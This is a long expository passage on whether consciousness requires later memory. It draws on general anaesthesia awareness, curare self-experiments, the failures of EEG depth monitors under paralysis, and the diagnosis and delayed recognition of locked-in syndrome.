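# Locked-in syndrome, general anaesthesia and the question whether consciousness requires later memory

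## What the question is, and the terms it needs

General anaesthesia is a reversible, drug-induced state in which people can undergo surgery that would otherwise be unbearable. A patient who wakes from it usually says something like "I felt nothing." The drugs may have stopped all experience, or the patient may have felt something and then lost every memory of it. The patient cannot tell which happened, because they have only their memory to go on, and it is blank in both cases.

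Locked-in syndrome follows certain kinds of brain damage that leave people awake and aware but take away their speech and nearly all their movement, usually sparing some movement of the eyes. These people can remember what happens to them but can hardly show that they are experiencing it. In a healthy adult, experiencing something, reacting to it and remembering it later occur together so regularly that ordinary speech barely distinguishes them. Consciousness here means only having experience, so a person is conscious if there is anything it is like to be in that person's state.

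Ludwig Wittgenstein noted the doubt about anaesthesia in *Zettel*, a collection of remarks from 1929 to 1948. In remark 403, he writes that most people hold that one feels nothing under an anaesthetic, but others say, "It could be that one feels, and simply forgets it completely" (English wording from the online essay *Inverse p-zombies*). In a second paragraph, which appears in the German text published by the Wittgenstein Project, he adds that if some people have this doubt and it never occurs to others, the absence of doubt could be far more general than it is. He does not take a side. In 1978, Daniel Dennett pressed the same worry with an imaginary anaesthetic that only paralyses and erases memory.

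"I felt nothing" is also a weaker statement than it sounds. Nilsen, Juel and colleagues (2022), in *Are we really unconscious in "unconscious" states?*, point out that people have access from the inside only to the presence of consciousness, since nobody can experience non-experience. The patient can honestly report only finding no memory of feeling anything. Nilsen and colleagues still accept that a brain-dead person with no electrical activity in the brain is unconscious. Alkire, Hudetz and Tononi (2008), in *Consciousness and Anesthesia*, argue that consciousness must vanish somewhere between the dose at which a patient stops responding and the dose at which the electroencephalogram (EEG), a scalp recording of brain activity, goes flat. Ordinary surgical anaesthesia lies between those two doses, so this argument doesn't settle whether patients under it are conscious.

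### Three claims about memory

The saying "if you can't remember it, it didn't happen to you" runs together three claims. The constitutive claim is about what consciousness is: an episode is conscious only if the person can remember it later. The evidential claim is about how anyone could know: the absence of later memory is good evidence that there was no consciousness. The moral claim is about value: an experience does not matter, or matters much less, if the person never remembers it. All three encourage the same relaxed attitude towards a patient who wakes without complaint, which is probably why people slide from one to another. But a person can accept one and reject another:

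- An anaesthetist rejects the constitutive claim and accepts the evidential one: experiences can vanish without trace, she thinks, but they rarely do, so a blank memory is still a good sign.
- A psychologist accepts the constitutive claim and rejects the evidential one: every experience leaves something that the right cue could bring back, he thinks, but one question in the recovery room is a poor cue.
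- A patient rejects the constitutive claim and accepts the moral one: he expects the endoscopy to hurt, and consents because the sedative will make him forget it.
- A nurse accepts the evidential claim and rejects the moral one: she doubts that her patients feel anything, and thinks that if one of them did, it would be just as bad for being forgotten.

If the constitutive claim were true, a patient who could never recover any memory of an operation would have had no experience of it, and the moral claim would apply to very little. But even if a lack of memory nearly always went with a lack of experience, it would not follow that consciousness consists in memory.

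A single well-attested experience that left no recoverable memory would therefore refute the constitutive claim. It would not affect the moral claim, which assumes that such experiences occur, and it would barely weaken the evidential claim, which depends on how common they are.

An unconscious patient will almost always report no experience, so the strength of that report as evidence depends on how often a conscious patient would give it too. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an observer initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a patient was conscious during an operation. If conscious patients forget the whole episode 1 per cent of the time, hearing "I felt nothing" should lower the observer's estimate to about 0.1 per cent. If they forget it 95 per cent of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 9.5 per cent. So the evidential claim can be sound for a sober person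 but have almost no force for someone under a drug that blocks memory.

Surgical patients seem to be closer to the bad case. In *General Anesthesia*, a review of what anaesthetics do to consciousness, Bonhomme, Staquet and colleagues (2019) hold that patients rarely have explicit recall of conscious episodes under anaesthesia, so asking them after recovery misses many of these episodes. Alkire and colleagues write that "retrospective oblivion is no proof of unconsciousness." On the moral claim, Bonhomme and colleagues cite a survey about which states people would find acceptable during an operation. Opinions differed, and depended heavily on the prospects of remembering and of pain.

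### What a general anaesthetic supplies

An anaesthetist usually aims to produce unconsciousness (or at least no awareness of the surroundings), amnesia, pain relief and immobility. Bonhomme and colleagues describe the usual method as a cocktail of drugs. A hypnotic, such as intravenous propofol or sevoflurane vapour, suppresses consciousness. An opioid limits the response to injury, and a neuromuscular blocker, such as rocuronium, keeps the muscles still. Amnesia mostly results from the hypnotic, though anaesthetists sometimes add a sedative such as midazolam, which interferes with forming new memories.

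Since a different drug does each job, one job can fail while the others succeed. A neuromuscular blocker acts where nerve meets muscle and does not sedate the brain, so a patient who receives too little hypnotic may lie awake without moving. The effects of a single drug can also begin at different doses. According to Alkire and colleagues, anaesthetics cause profound amnesia at much lower doses than those near the threshold of unconsciousness, so at some doses a patient may be awake and not remember it later.

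The combination also makes its own failures hard to detect, because it suppresses the signs that might reveal consciousness. The anaesthesiologist George Mashour and the philosopher Eric LaRock made this point in a 2008 paper that *Inverse p-zombies* quotes at length. The breathing tube stops the patient from speaking, the blocker stops movement, and the opioid dampens the reaction to pain. Mashour and LaRock call a patient who appears insensible but is awake an "inverse zombie", the reverse of the philosopher's zombie, which behaves like a conscious person but has no experience. The inverse zombie need only resemble an unconscious patient in outward behaviour, and their brains may differ.

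Responsiveness, meaning an observable reaction to a command or a stimulus, has nevertheless been the working test of consciousness. Alkire and colleagues note that clinicians have treated failure to move on command as unconsciousness for as long as they have had anaesthesia. But a conscious patient may not respond. Low doses of ketamine, an anaesthetic that leaves much of the cortex active, can take away the motivation to obey. A response does not prove consciousness either. In remark 396 of *Zettel*, Wittgenstein imagines an unconscious man, for instance under an anaesthetic, who says "I am conscious", and asks whether anyone would reply that he must know. Sleepwalkers are a more realistic example. They do complicated things, and how much they experience while doing them is disputed.

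Neurologists and philosophers mostly use "awareness" to mean subjective experience. In the operating theatre, as Mashour (2022) explains in *Consciousness*, the word is shorthand for unwanted awareness during intended general anaesthesia *with explicit recall afterwards*. A hospital's rate of "awareness" in that sense excludes patients who were awake and forgot. Anyone who reads it as the frequency of consciousness during surgery has tacitly assumed the evidential claim.

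### Stages of memory

Remembering an operation the next morning takes several steps. Working memory holds information for seconds while a person uses it, such as a telephone number they are about to dial. Encoding turns what is happening into a trace that could last. Consolidation stabilises the trace over the following minutes, hours and days, and retrieval finds it again. A patient who was conscious during the operation may later say "I felt nothing" because encoding, consolidation or retrieval failed, and the statement alone is not enough to tell which one failed.

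The timing of the interview also matters. Nilsen and colleagues observe that dreams under propofol and many other anaesthetics fade quickly from memory, so people interviewed as they wake may report dreams they would have forgotten an hour later. For the same reason, Bonhomme and colleagues advise experimenters to ask immediately.

Explicit recall is the ability to remember an event and report it afterwards. Implicit memory is an event's effect on later behaviour or feeling, without any recollection of the event. A person with anterograde amnesia does not form lasting memories of what happens after a drug or an injury takes effect, but may still hold a conversation, because working memory can survive when long-term storage fails.

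Arguments about anaesthesia often confuse needing working memory for a few seconds with needing a memory hours later. Almost any test of responsiveness requires working memory, because someone told to squeeze a hand has to keep the instruction in mind until the hand has moved. A yes-or-no code demands much more, as Aubinet, Gillet and Regnier (2025) describe in *Disorders of Consciousness, Language and Communication Following Severe Brain Injury*. A patient who looks up for "yes" and down for "no" must understand the question, recall the code and hold both question and answer in mind together. The standard bedside scale requires six correct answers out of six to questions such as whether the examiner is clapping, and some patients who have clearly regained consciousness find such questions hard. Alkire and colleagues suggest that patients near the threshold of anaesthesia may also fail to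 respond because they immediately forget what to do.

Experience itself may require some brief memory. Hearing a melody as a melody, for example, seems to involve keeping the last few notes in mind. Philosophers who separate phenomenal consciousness (experience itself) from access consciousness (the availability of experience to reasoning, working memory and report) disagree about whether the former can occur without the latter. Someone who thinks it cannot has a reason to require working memory, but not a reason to require that the experience be remembered the next day. The constitutive claim needs a separate argument to extend the requirement from seconds to hours.

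### Connected and disconnected consciousness

A patient under anaesthesia who has connected consciousness experiences the outside world, such as a voice or an incision. In disconnected consciousness, the patient's experience comes from within, as in a dream, without awareness of the surroundings. An unconscious patient experiences nothing, though an arm may still pull away from a painful stimulus by reflex.

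Bonhomme and colleagues compare the memories that each of these states can leave. Explicit recall can follow disconnected or connected consciousness, though it is probably rare after connected episodes, and it does not follow unconsciousness. Implicit memory can follow any of the three. If they are right, neither an effect on later behaviour nor a lack of memory proves whether someone was conscious.

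The distinction also changes what counts as a successful anaesthetic. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum*, a 2026 review, treats consciousness, connectedness and responsiveness as three separable properties, and reports that some theorists define the clinical aim as preventing connected experience. By that standard, an anaesthetic can succeed even if the patient dreams of a beach during the operation. Such a patient is conscious while dreaming, so general anaesthesia cannot be equated with unconsciousness.

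### Coma, the vegetative state, the minimally conscious state and locked-in syndrome

Neurologists sort patients with severe brain injuries by wakefulness, also called arousal, and by awareness. One can be present without the other. *Can she hear me?* (Hawkins, 2026) describes patients who open their eyes and go through cycles of sleep and waking but show no awareness of their environment. The older name for this condition is the vegetative state. Many clinicians now prefer "unresponsive wakefulness syndrome", which is less demeaning and more closely describes what an examiner can see.

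| Condition | Wakefulness | Awareness | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coma | Absent; the eyes stay closed | No sign of it | Reflexes only |
| Vegetative state (unresponsive wakefulness syndrome) | Present | No sign of it | Eye opening, yawning, grimacing; nothing purposeful |
| Minimally conscious state | Present | Clear but inconsistent signs | Some purposeful acts, such as following an object with the eyes or obeying a simple command |
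| Locked-in syndrome | Present | Preserved | Limbs and speech paralysed; usually some eye movement |
| Complete locked-in state | Present | Preserved | No voluntary movement at all |

Coma lasts from hours to about four weeks, unless doctors prolong it with drugs. Aubinet and colleagues divide the minimally conscious state into a "plus" form, with evidence of language such as obeying commands, and a "minus" form without it. They exclude locked-in syndrome from the disorders of consciousness because these patients remain aware and able to think, and have lost only the ability to move.

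For the first three conditions, the entries under awareness record only what an examiner has been able to detect, and the examination relies heavily on language. Aubinet and colleagues cite a study of fully conscious people with global aphasia, a severe loss of both speech and comprehension, in which half were rated as minimally conscious on the standard scale. Covert consciousness is the general term for consciousness that a bedside examination does not reveal. Neurologists use the term cognitive motor dissociation when a patient's brain activity shows that they are following commands but their behaviour does not.

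A surgical patient who is awake under a full dose of a neuromuscular blocker resembles the people in the last two rows of the table, except that the paralysis will wear off. The complete locked-in state is the closer match, because the drug also paralyses the muscles that move the eyes.

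## Volunteers paralysed while fully awake

Drug-induced paralysis wears off, so a healthy person can undergo it awake and describe it afterwards. A small number of volunteers, many of them anaesthetists, have done this since the 1940s. The earliest wanted to know whether the drug dulls the mind as well as paralysing the muscles. Later volunteers already knew that it does not, and were testing whether the brain monitors used in operating theatres would show that they were awake.

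### How a neuromuscular blocker works

A nerve makes a muscle contract by releasing acetylcholine, a chemical messenger, into the gap between them, where it binds to receptors on the muscle fibre. Curare, a plant extract that South American hunters put on their arrows, occupies those receptors without activating them. The brain can still send a command along the nerve, but the muscle does not contract. Rocuronium works in the same way. Suxamethonium (succinylcholine in American usage) also causes paralysis, but it does so by activating the receptors and holding them in that state until the muscle stops responding.

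The French physiologist Claude Bernard found where curare acts in the body in the nineteenth century. In *Curare*, a 1940s article from the Cleveland Clinic, Hale describes two of Bernard's experiments. In one, Bernard tied off the blood vessels of a single muscle in a frog so that the curare could not reach it, and poisoned the rest of the animal. The muscle still contracted when he stimulated its nerve. In the other, he bathed a nerve in curare and found that it could still make an unpoisoned muscle contract. The drug therefore had to act where the nerve meets the muscle. The brain uses acetylcholine too, but the molecules of these drugs carry a permanent electric charge, so very little of an ordinary dose passes from the blood into the brain.

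According to Hale, the muscles of the eyes, face, jaw and throat fail first, then those of the trunk and limbs, and the diaphragm last. The patient suffocates without artificial ventilation but recovers with it. In 1814 the naturalist Charles Waterton used bellows to keep a poisoned donkey alive for about four hours, and she lived for nearly 25 more years.

Animals given curare could not report what they felt, and the drug seemed to abolish feeling. In 1811 the surgeon Benjamin Brodie watched guinea pigs go limp and stop breathing, and concluded that the poison acted on the brain. Later in the century physiologists used curare to keep animals still during experiments, and many assumed that it also spared them pain. The Association of Anaesthetists' *Doctor says relax* quotes an early verdict that "the animal feels, but cannot show it." *Making the anaesthetised animal into a boundary object*,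 a history of Britain's 1875 inquiry into vivisection, describes how Bernard disputed the assumption that curare relieved pain, partly by citing people who had survived curare poisoning and reported that they had stayed conscious throughout.

### Curare enters surgery

Surgeons operating inside the abdomen need the patient's muscles to be slack. Before the 1940s anaesthetists relaxed them with deep anaesthesia, but patients on higher doses sometimes never woke up, according to an account from McGill University. In January 1942 Harold Griffith and Enid Johnson, at the Homeopathic Hospital of Montreal, began giving a purified curare extract to patients already anaesthetised with the gas cyclopropane. Wood Library-Museum's *Curare*, a collection of historical papers, reprints their report on the first 25 patients. In many cases they lightened the anaesthetic until the patient's abdomen began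 to strain, to see whether curare would relax it. One abdomen was "soft as dough" within a minute. Griffith and Johnson warned that curare was "in no sense an anesthetic agent".

Their success nevertheless removed the main reason for keeping patients deeply anaesthetised. In *From Blue to Pink*, an anaesthetist from Bristol recalls that anaesthesia with the new relaxants "should be very light". Muscle tension had also been a sign that an anaesthetic was too weak, and paralysed patients could no longer show it.

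Some doctors apparently went much further and operated with curare but no general anaesthetic. UCSF's *The Flying Death and Other Adventures in Anesthesia* (2016) states that in the 1940s some infants and children had operations with curare as the only agent. Those old enough to talk complained afterwards that they had felt everything and had been unable to move or cry out. The Curious Clinicians' *The Man Who Purposefully Paralyzed Himself*, from a medical podcast, adds that some clinicians believed curare was a sedative and gave it with a local anaesthetic or with nothing else. Neither account names a hospital or gives the number of patients, so it is unclear how often this happened. Hale provides some support from the period, writing that curare "is not satisfactory when used alone", partly because of the discomfort of a patient who cannot control the throat and jaw. He does not mention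 the pain of the surgery there.

According to UCSF, the children's complaints prompted Scott Smith, an American anaesthetist, to take the drug himself. If so, at least one doctor took the children seriously, but their word did not settle the matter. There was some scientific reason for doubt, since Hale mentions experiments in which tubocurarine, the active ingredient, suppressed electrical activity in the brains of frogs. But a child's description of pain during an operation is much more direct evidence than activity in a frog's brain. The wider profession was slow to consider the effects of such an experience. *Magnitude and Associated Factors of Awareness with Recall under General Anesthesia* dates the medical literature's first acknowledgement of lasting psychological harm to the 1970s.

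### Scott Smith's experiment on himself

Smith's colleagues paralysed him on 10 January 1946, and he published the result with Brown, Toman and Goodman in 1947 as *The lack of cerebral effects of d-tubocurarine*. The Curious Clinicians retell the experiment from the paper's timed record. The team attached Smith to an EEG and agreed that he would talk for as long as he could, then communicate with whatever muscles he still controlled. Once those failed, he would have no way to answer.

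At 2.11 p.m. Smith's colleagues started an infusion of 200 units of tubocurarine over 15 minutes. That was the top of the range of opening doses in surgery, according to Hale's figures. Smith felt a little dizzy but wide awake. By 2.20 he could not speak, though he could nod and twitch his fingers. His colleagues kept asking whether he was awake, and he kept moving a limb to tell them that he was. When asked, he indicated that he did not need a breathing tube. Since he could still move, they gave him more of the drug.

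At 2.26 he still answered questions correctly and felt pain when his colleagues tested for it. By then he could not breathe for himself, clear his throat or open his eyes. When someone lifted his eyelids, he saw double. Over roughly the next 20 minutes he lost the rest of his voluntary movement, and at 2.45 his colleagues put a tube into his windpipe. Six minutes later they gave him the first of several doses of neostigmine, which reverses the block by slowing the breakdown of acetylcholine. By six o'clock he felt weak but otherwise normal.

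In an interview thirty years later, Smith remembered choking, a feeling of drowning, and panic so severe that he felt almost psychotic. He "would give anything to be able to take one deep breath", and the few seconds it took to place the tube had seemed unusually long. His memory could have changed over thirty years, and he was a single subject who presumably had expectations about the result. But he was answering his colleagues during the first part of the experiment, so for that part they did not need to rely on his memory.

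*Featured Poison* (Nature's Poisons, 2014) describes a similar trial in which Frederick Prescott, research director at the Wellcome Research Institute, took tubocurarine. He was terrified, gasped for breath as mucus filled his airway, and lost consciousness just as his colleagues began artificial respiration. He called it "a very unpleasant experience". His trial is weaker evidence than Smith's about the drug's effect on the mind because he passed out, probably from lack of oxygen.

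### The bispectral index

Anaesthetists now know that a paralysed patient may be awake, but they still need to tell whether a particular patient is. Many use the bispectral index (BIS), a single number that a monitor calculates from the EEG picked up by electrodes on the forehead. *Detection of attempted movement from the EEG during neuromuscular block* (Blokland, Spyrou and colleagues, 2015) describes a scale from 0, a flat EEG, to 100, awake, with a recommended range of 40 to 60 for surgery. The developers of the index fitted it to recordings from patients under various anaesthetics, so it measures what those drugs typically do to the EEG. Blokland and colleagues stress that no value cleanly separates conscious patients from unconscious ones.

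Jin, Baik and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of neuromuscular blockade on phase lag entropy and bispectral index*, list its three ingredients. The burst suppression ratio reflects how much of the recording is nearly flat. SynchFastSlow comes from an analysis of how waves of different frequencies relate to one another. Both count most during deep anaesthesia. The BetaRatio counts most under light sedation, and it compares the power of fast and slower waves:

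BetaRatio = log (power at 30–40 Hz ÷ power at 11–20 Hz)

Forehead muscles also produce electrical activity at 30 to 40 Hz, and the electrodes pick it up along with the brain's. Suppose, for illustration, that the brain produces 1 unit of power in the fast band and 20 in the slower one, and that muscle adds 9 units to the fast band. The ratio is 10 to 20, and its logarithm (to base 10) is about −0.3. Paralysis removes the 9 units from muscle, so the ratio drops to 1 to 20 and the logarithm to about −1.3, although the brain's activity has not changed. Even closing the eyes has a small effect of this kind. When Jin and colleagues asked 37 awake patients to close their eyes, their average BIS fell from 95 to 90, and the monitor's reading of muscle activity also fell.

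In 2003 Messner and colleagues tested the BIS on themselves. According to *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1*, the three took suxamethonium without an anaesthetic, and their lowest BIS values ranged from 9 to 64. A value of 9 normally indicates an almost flat EEG. But they used an early version of the software and kept no copy of the underlying EEG, so nobody could check afterwards whether it looked like an awake person's.

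Schuller and colleagues repeated the test in 2015 with ten volunteers who worked in anaesthesia. Each received suxamethonium and then rocuronium, with a cuff keeping the drugs out of one arm so that the volunteer could answer by hand. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* reports that the median BIS fell to 66 under suxamethonium (interquartile range 60–75) and to 73 under rocuronium (66–77), and returned to normal as the paralysis ended. This time the researchers kept the full EEG, which was unchanged except for the loss of muscle activity and eye movement traces.

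Median BIS values of 66 and 73 are above the surgical range, so an anaesthetist might still suspect that the patient was too lightly anaesthetised, but the values would look like sedation. In Jin and colleagues' patients, BIS averaged 76 when propofol stopped them from opening their eyes on command. Schuller's volunteers typically scored lower while fully awake, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different people and conditions.

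The monitor could be right if paralysis itself made people less alert. Anaesthetists used to believe something like this, reasoning that relaxed muscles send fewer signals to the brain and so arouse it less. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* identifies this belief as the origin of the "Liverpool technique", which relied mainly on deep paralysis and less on hypnotic drugs. The article disputes the belief because blockers leave most sensation intact, the missing fast activity probably came from muscle, and volunteers find trying to move while paralysed distressing, which should make them more alert. It also reports a lowest BIS of 44 among the awake volunteers it discusses, well within the range for surgery. The best evidence against the theory is that Schuller's volunteers were answering by hand while the index was down.

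Other monitors have the same weakness. Schuller and colleagues later played the 2015 recordings into a GE Entropy monitor, 30 times each, and both of its indices fell. *Response of the Conox quantitative electroencephalographic monitor to neuromuscular block* (Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery, 2025) reports their test of a third device.

Muscle activity affects the BIS less once a patient is properly anaesthetised. Jin and colleagues gave rocuronium to 19 patients whom propofol had already made unresponsive, and saline to 18 others. The BIS drifted down in both groups, with no significant difference. So the error is largest in awake patients, whom an anaesthetist most needs the monitor to detect.

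### Separating muscle activity from awareness

Commercial indices are partly designed around muscle activity, so measures developed to track consciousness itself might not share their failure. Halder, Juel and colleagues (2026) tested many of these measures in *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures*. Researchers usually validate such a measure by comparing people who are awake with people who are asleep or anaesthetised. Awareness and muscle activity are both lower in sleep and anaesthesia, so a measure that responded only to muscle activity would pass.

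Halder and colleagues used recordings that an Australian laboratory had made between 2006 and 2008. Four of the ten volunteers could not tolerate being awake with a laryngeal mask, a breathing device that sits over the top of the windpipe. The laboratory recorded the other six volunteers' EEG with the mask in place before paralysing them. Anaesthetists then put a tourniquet on one arm to keep that hand from being paralysed, injected the paralysing drug cisatracurium and took over the volunteers' breathing, which they adjusted for comfort in response to hand signals. The volunteers could communicate with that hand for up to 18 minutes, until the arm needed its blood supply back. The anaesthetists then sedated them with propofol until the paralysis wore off.

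That gave three conditions, shown here with the average values of two of the measures:

| Condition | Muscle activity | Awareness | Signal complexity | Alpha power (logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awake, unparalysed | Present | Present | 0.84 | −12.27 |
| Awake, paralysed | Absent | Present | 0.62 | −12.20 |
| Sedated, paralysed | Absent | Presumed absent | 0.55 | −11.63 |

A measure of awareness should stay the same between the two awake conditions, which differ only in muscle activity, but change between the two paralysed conditions, where muscle activity is absent and awareness presumably differs.

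Signal complexity here means Lempel–Ziv complexity, which is higher the less a signal repeats itself. Researchers have favoured it because it drops under anaesthesia. In these volunteers, about three quarters of the drop took place when they became paralysed, while they were still wide awake. The drop was greatest at the electrodes near large muscles. Muscle activity is irregular and seems to have supplied much of the complexity. Alpha power, the strength of waves at 8 to 13 Hz, barely changed with paralysis and rose with propofol.

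Halder and colleagues also trained a computer program to classify five-second segments of EEG as aware or unaware. They trained it on only the ordinary waking and sedated recordings from five volunteers and tested it on the sixth, repeating this until each volunteer had been the test case. Using only complexity, the program separated ordinary wakefulness from sedation almost perfectly. However, it classified 0 per cent of the awake, paralysed segments as aware, compared with 93 per cent when it used alpha power.

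With only six volunteers, the 95 per cent confidence intervals are wide, at 0 to 39 per cent for complexity and 44 to 97 per cent for alpha power. Complexity's failure is still convincing, because the top of its interval is below half and paralysis had a large effect in the same direction in every volunteer. Alpha power's success could be mostly luck, and Halder and colleagues do not recommend it as a general test. About 4 per cent of patients under sevoflurane or desflurane show no alpha waves, other drugs affect alpha waves differently, and there is no obvious theoretical reason why alpha should matter for awareness. In a wider search through 55 measures, the two best were power between 1 and 20 Hz, with an overall accuracy of 93 per cent, and the ratio of low-frequency to high-frequency power, with 95 per cent. Both need a fresh test, because they were picked from so many measures using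 only six people.

Blokland and colleagues instead looked for attempts to move. They paralysed one forearm in each of four awake volunteers and asked them to keep trying to move the hand whenever they heard a sound. A program used the EEG to distinguish trying from resting and was right about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The volunteers were cooperative and had no anaesthetic in their brains, so attempts to move would be much harder to detect in a surgical patient. The method would also miss anyone who was awake but not trying to move.

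### Memory after paralysis and after propofol

Smith could make no signal during the last part of his experiment. His EEG showed a waking pattern, which suggested he was conscious, but his later account was the only direct evidence of what he experienced. His recollection of how long the tube seemed to take weighs against the possibility that he blacked out and later filled the gap with what he knew must have happened. It concerns a moment after he had lost all voluntary movement, and it is more specific than a reconstruction would need to be.

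In another experiment, Simon Gandevia and colleagues paralysed themselves with atracurium, another blocker, and tried to move their limbs. In a passage quoted in *Conscious Action/Zombie Action*, all of them reported a strong sense of effort, as if trying to shift an enormous weight. They also had illusions of movement, sometimes in the wrong direction. When they tried to bend their fingers, for example, they felt them straighten slightly. Nobody had expected this, and when several people independently remember the same surprising sensation, the simplest explanation is that they had it. In these experiments, later memory confirms that the volunteers were conscious while they could not respond.

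These experiments don't refute the constitutive claim, because the volunteers did remember, but they make it look odd. At 2.26 Smith was answering questions correctly, and no one yet knew whether he would remember doing so. If being conscious at 2.26 required a memory that evening, then a blow to the head at four o'clock could have made it true that he had felt nothing. A defender could reply that the experience only had to be capable, at the time, of leaving a memory. This version is more plausible but harder to test, because having no memory would no longer show that the person had been unconscious.

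None of Halder's six volunteers recalled anything from the propofol phase, including the electric pulses to a leg nerve that the anaesthetists used to check the paralysis. Halder and colleagues treat this cautiously, because propofol causes amnesia, the doses were suited to deep sedation rather than surgery, and by then no volunteer had an unparalysed hand to signal with. "Presumed absent" in the table is therefore an assumption. The complexity result does not depend on it, because complexity dropped from one condition to another while the volunteers were certainly awake in both. The alpha power result does depend on it, because if some of the six had experiences under propofol and then forgot them, alpha power was detecting the drug, and its 93 per cent is little guide to awareness.

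## Locked-in syndrome

A stroke in the brainstem can paralyse someone almost as completely as curare paralysed Smith, and the paralysis may last for decades. Smith's colleagues knew he was awake when they began and had agreed on signals with him, but a doctor who finds a stroke patient lying motionless has neither advantage.

### What the lesion cuts and what it spares

The pons is the middle part of the brainstem. Commands for voluntary movement come down from the cortex through the front of the pons in two sets of fibres. The corticospinal tracts continue to the spinal cord and control the limbs and trunk. The corticobulbar tracts end in the brainstem, on the nerve cells that control the face, jaw, tongue and throat. Damage to the front of the pons on both sides cuts both sets of fibres, so the patient cannot move or speak even though the muscles and their nerves are healthy.

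The usual cause is a haemorrhage in the pons or a blockage of the basilar artery, which runs up the front of the pons. According to *Locked-In Syndrome*, a review of long-term care, a blockage halfway along the artery destroys the front of the pons but spares the tegmentum, the part behind. The tegmentum helps keep the cortex awake, and most signals from the ears and body pass through it on their way up. Patients are therefore awake and can hear, and many can feel pain, although the review also lists loss of sensation among the features of the syndrome.

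Vertical eye movements often survive when sideways ones are lost because different parts of the brainstem control them. The nerve cells that turn the eyes sideways are in the pons, where the damage often reaches them or their inputs. Those that move the eyes up and down are higher, in the midbrain, as are the cells that raise the upper eyelid. A patient can blink by relaxing the muscle that holds the lid up, even if the facial muscle that squeezes the eye shut no longer works. If the damage extends into the midbrain, the patient may lose these movements too.

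Other diseases can cause similar paralysis in different ways. Guillain–Barré syndrome, an inflammation of the nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, can temporarily paralyse every muscle, including those of the eyes. In amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the nerve cells that control movement die over months or years, and patients usually lose eye movement last.

### The name and the three forms

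The American neurologists Fred Plum and Jerome Posner named the syndrome in 1966, but novelists had described it long before. In *The Count of Monte Cristo*, Alexandre Dumas's Monsieur Noirtier, "a corpse with living eyes", communicates by blinking while a helper points to words in a dictionary. Laureys, Pellas and Van Eeckhout (2005), in *The locked-in syndrome*, give "pseudocoma" as another name, which reflects other people's tendency to mistake the syndrome for a coma.

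In 1979 Bauer and colleagues divided the syndrome into three forms. In the classical form, the patient can only blink and move the eyes vertically. In the incomplete form, some other voluntary movement remains, often in a finger or toe. The total form is the complete locked-in state. *Locked-in syndrome in Sweden, an explorative study of persons who underwent rehabilitation* (Svernling, Törnbom and colleagues, 2019) found only ten confirmed cases in Sweden's national rehabilitation register for 2007 to 2014. Six were classical, four were incomplete and none was total. A patient with the total form would be hard to enter in such a register because, as Svernling and colleagues point out, doctors need an EEG to establish that the patient is conscious.

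Patients can pass from one form of the syndrome to another. Gosseries, Bruno and colleagues (2009), in *Consciousness in the Locked-in Syndrome*, report that of 95 members of a French patients' association, 92 per cent had recovered some head movement and 65 per cent a small movement in an arm, hand or finger.

### Diagnosis at the bedside

The American Congress of Rehabilitation Medicine defines locked-in syndrome by five signs: eyes that stay open, preserved basic cognition, little or no voice, paralysis or severe weakness of all four limbs, and communication mainly through the eyes. An examiner can confirm the patient's cognition and ability to communicate only by asking the patient something and watching the eyes and eyelids for an answer.

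1. The examiner lifts the patient's eyelids if they are closed. Some patients cannot raise them, and look comatose for that reason alone.
2. The examiner asks the patient to look up, look down and blink. Asking for a squeeze of the hand or a glance to the side is not enough, since the lesion may have abolished both. *Locked–in Syndrome in a Nigerian male with Multiple Sclerosis* singles out failure to test vertical eye movements as a way of missing the diagnosis.
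3. The examiner repeats the commands, preferably at different times of day. Alertness fluctuates in the first weeks, and one blink could be a reflex.
4. Examiner and patient settle on a code, such as one blink for "yes" and two for "no", based on whichever movement the patient makes best. Everyone then uses the same code.
5. The examiner asks questions with known answers, followed by harder commands. *Differential Diagnosis and Management of Incomplete Locked-In Syndrome after Traumatic Brain Injury* describes a woman who could carry out three-step commands with her eyes. By her fifth week in hospital she answered every question about herself and her situation correctly.
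6. Reflexes help to locate the damage. In the same woman, the big toe turned up when an examiner stroked the sole (Babinski's sign), which indicates damage to the corticospinal tracts. Her eyes still compensated for movements of her head, a reflex that depends on connections at the back of the brainstem. Together these pointed to the front of it. An MRI scan can then show the lesion.

An EEG can suggest locked-in syndrome but cannot confirm it or rule it out. Doctors should consider the syndrome if an apparently unconscious patient has a fairly normal EEG that changes in response to sounds or touch. However, Gosseries and colleagues cite three locked-in patients whose EEG showed alpha waves that no stimulus altered, a pattern that doctors associate with coma.

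### How long recognition takes

Gosseries and colleagues summarise the best figures on delay, which come from a survey of 44 members of the French association by León-Carrión and colleagues. The first person to realise that the patient was conscious was a relative in 55 per cent of cases and the treating doctor in 23 per cent. Recognition took an average of 78 days after the brain injury. Gosseries and colleagues add that several patients waited more than four years. Three delays of four years would by themselves raise the average for 44 people to about 100 days, so the longest cases presumably came from outside the group used for the average.

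The 78 days also include time when some patients were in a coma or only intermittently alert, so the figure overstates how long people lay conscious and unrecognised. But the survey could reach only people whom somebody had eventually recognised as conscious. It misses those who died while doctors still thought them unconscious and those who are still unrecognised. Families who join an association may also be unusually attentive, which would inflate the relatives' share. Still, relatives have an advantage because they spend hours at the bedside and know what would make the patient react.

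Neurologists do much better with written cases. *Diagnostic and ethical challenges in disorders of consciousness and locked-in syndrome* reports a survey in which 503 German neurologists each diagnosed one written case. Of those given the locked-in patient, 94 per cent were right, compared with 79 per cent of those given the patient in a vegetative state. About one in six of the neurologists invited took part, and they may have been more interested in the subject than the rest. More importantly, a written case describes the patient's signs, which are hard to find at the bedside. Misdiagnosis can still last for years, and *Conscious While Being Considered in an Unresponsive Wakefulness Syndrome for 20 Years* describes a patient for whom it lasted two decades.

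Patients' recollections of being thought unconscious come from memoirs, which only those who survived, found a way to communicate and had the stamina to dictate a book could produce. Julia Tavalaro had a brain haemorrhage in 1966, was in a coma for about seven months and woke in a New York care home where she was known as "the vegetable". In 1973 her family saw her try to smile at a dirty joke, and a speech therapist brought a letter board. Tavalaro remembered waiting through the night in pain, hoping someone would come.

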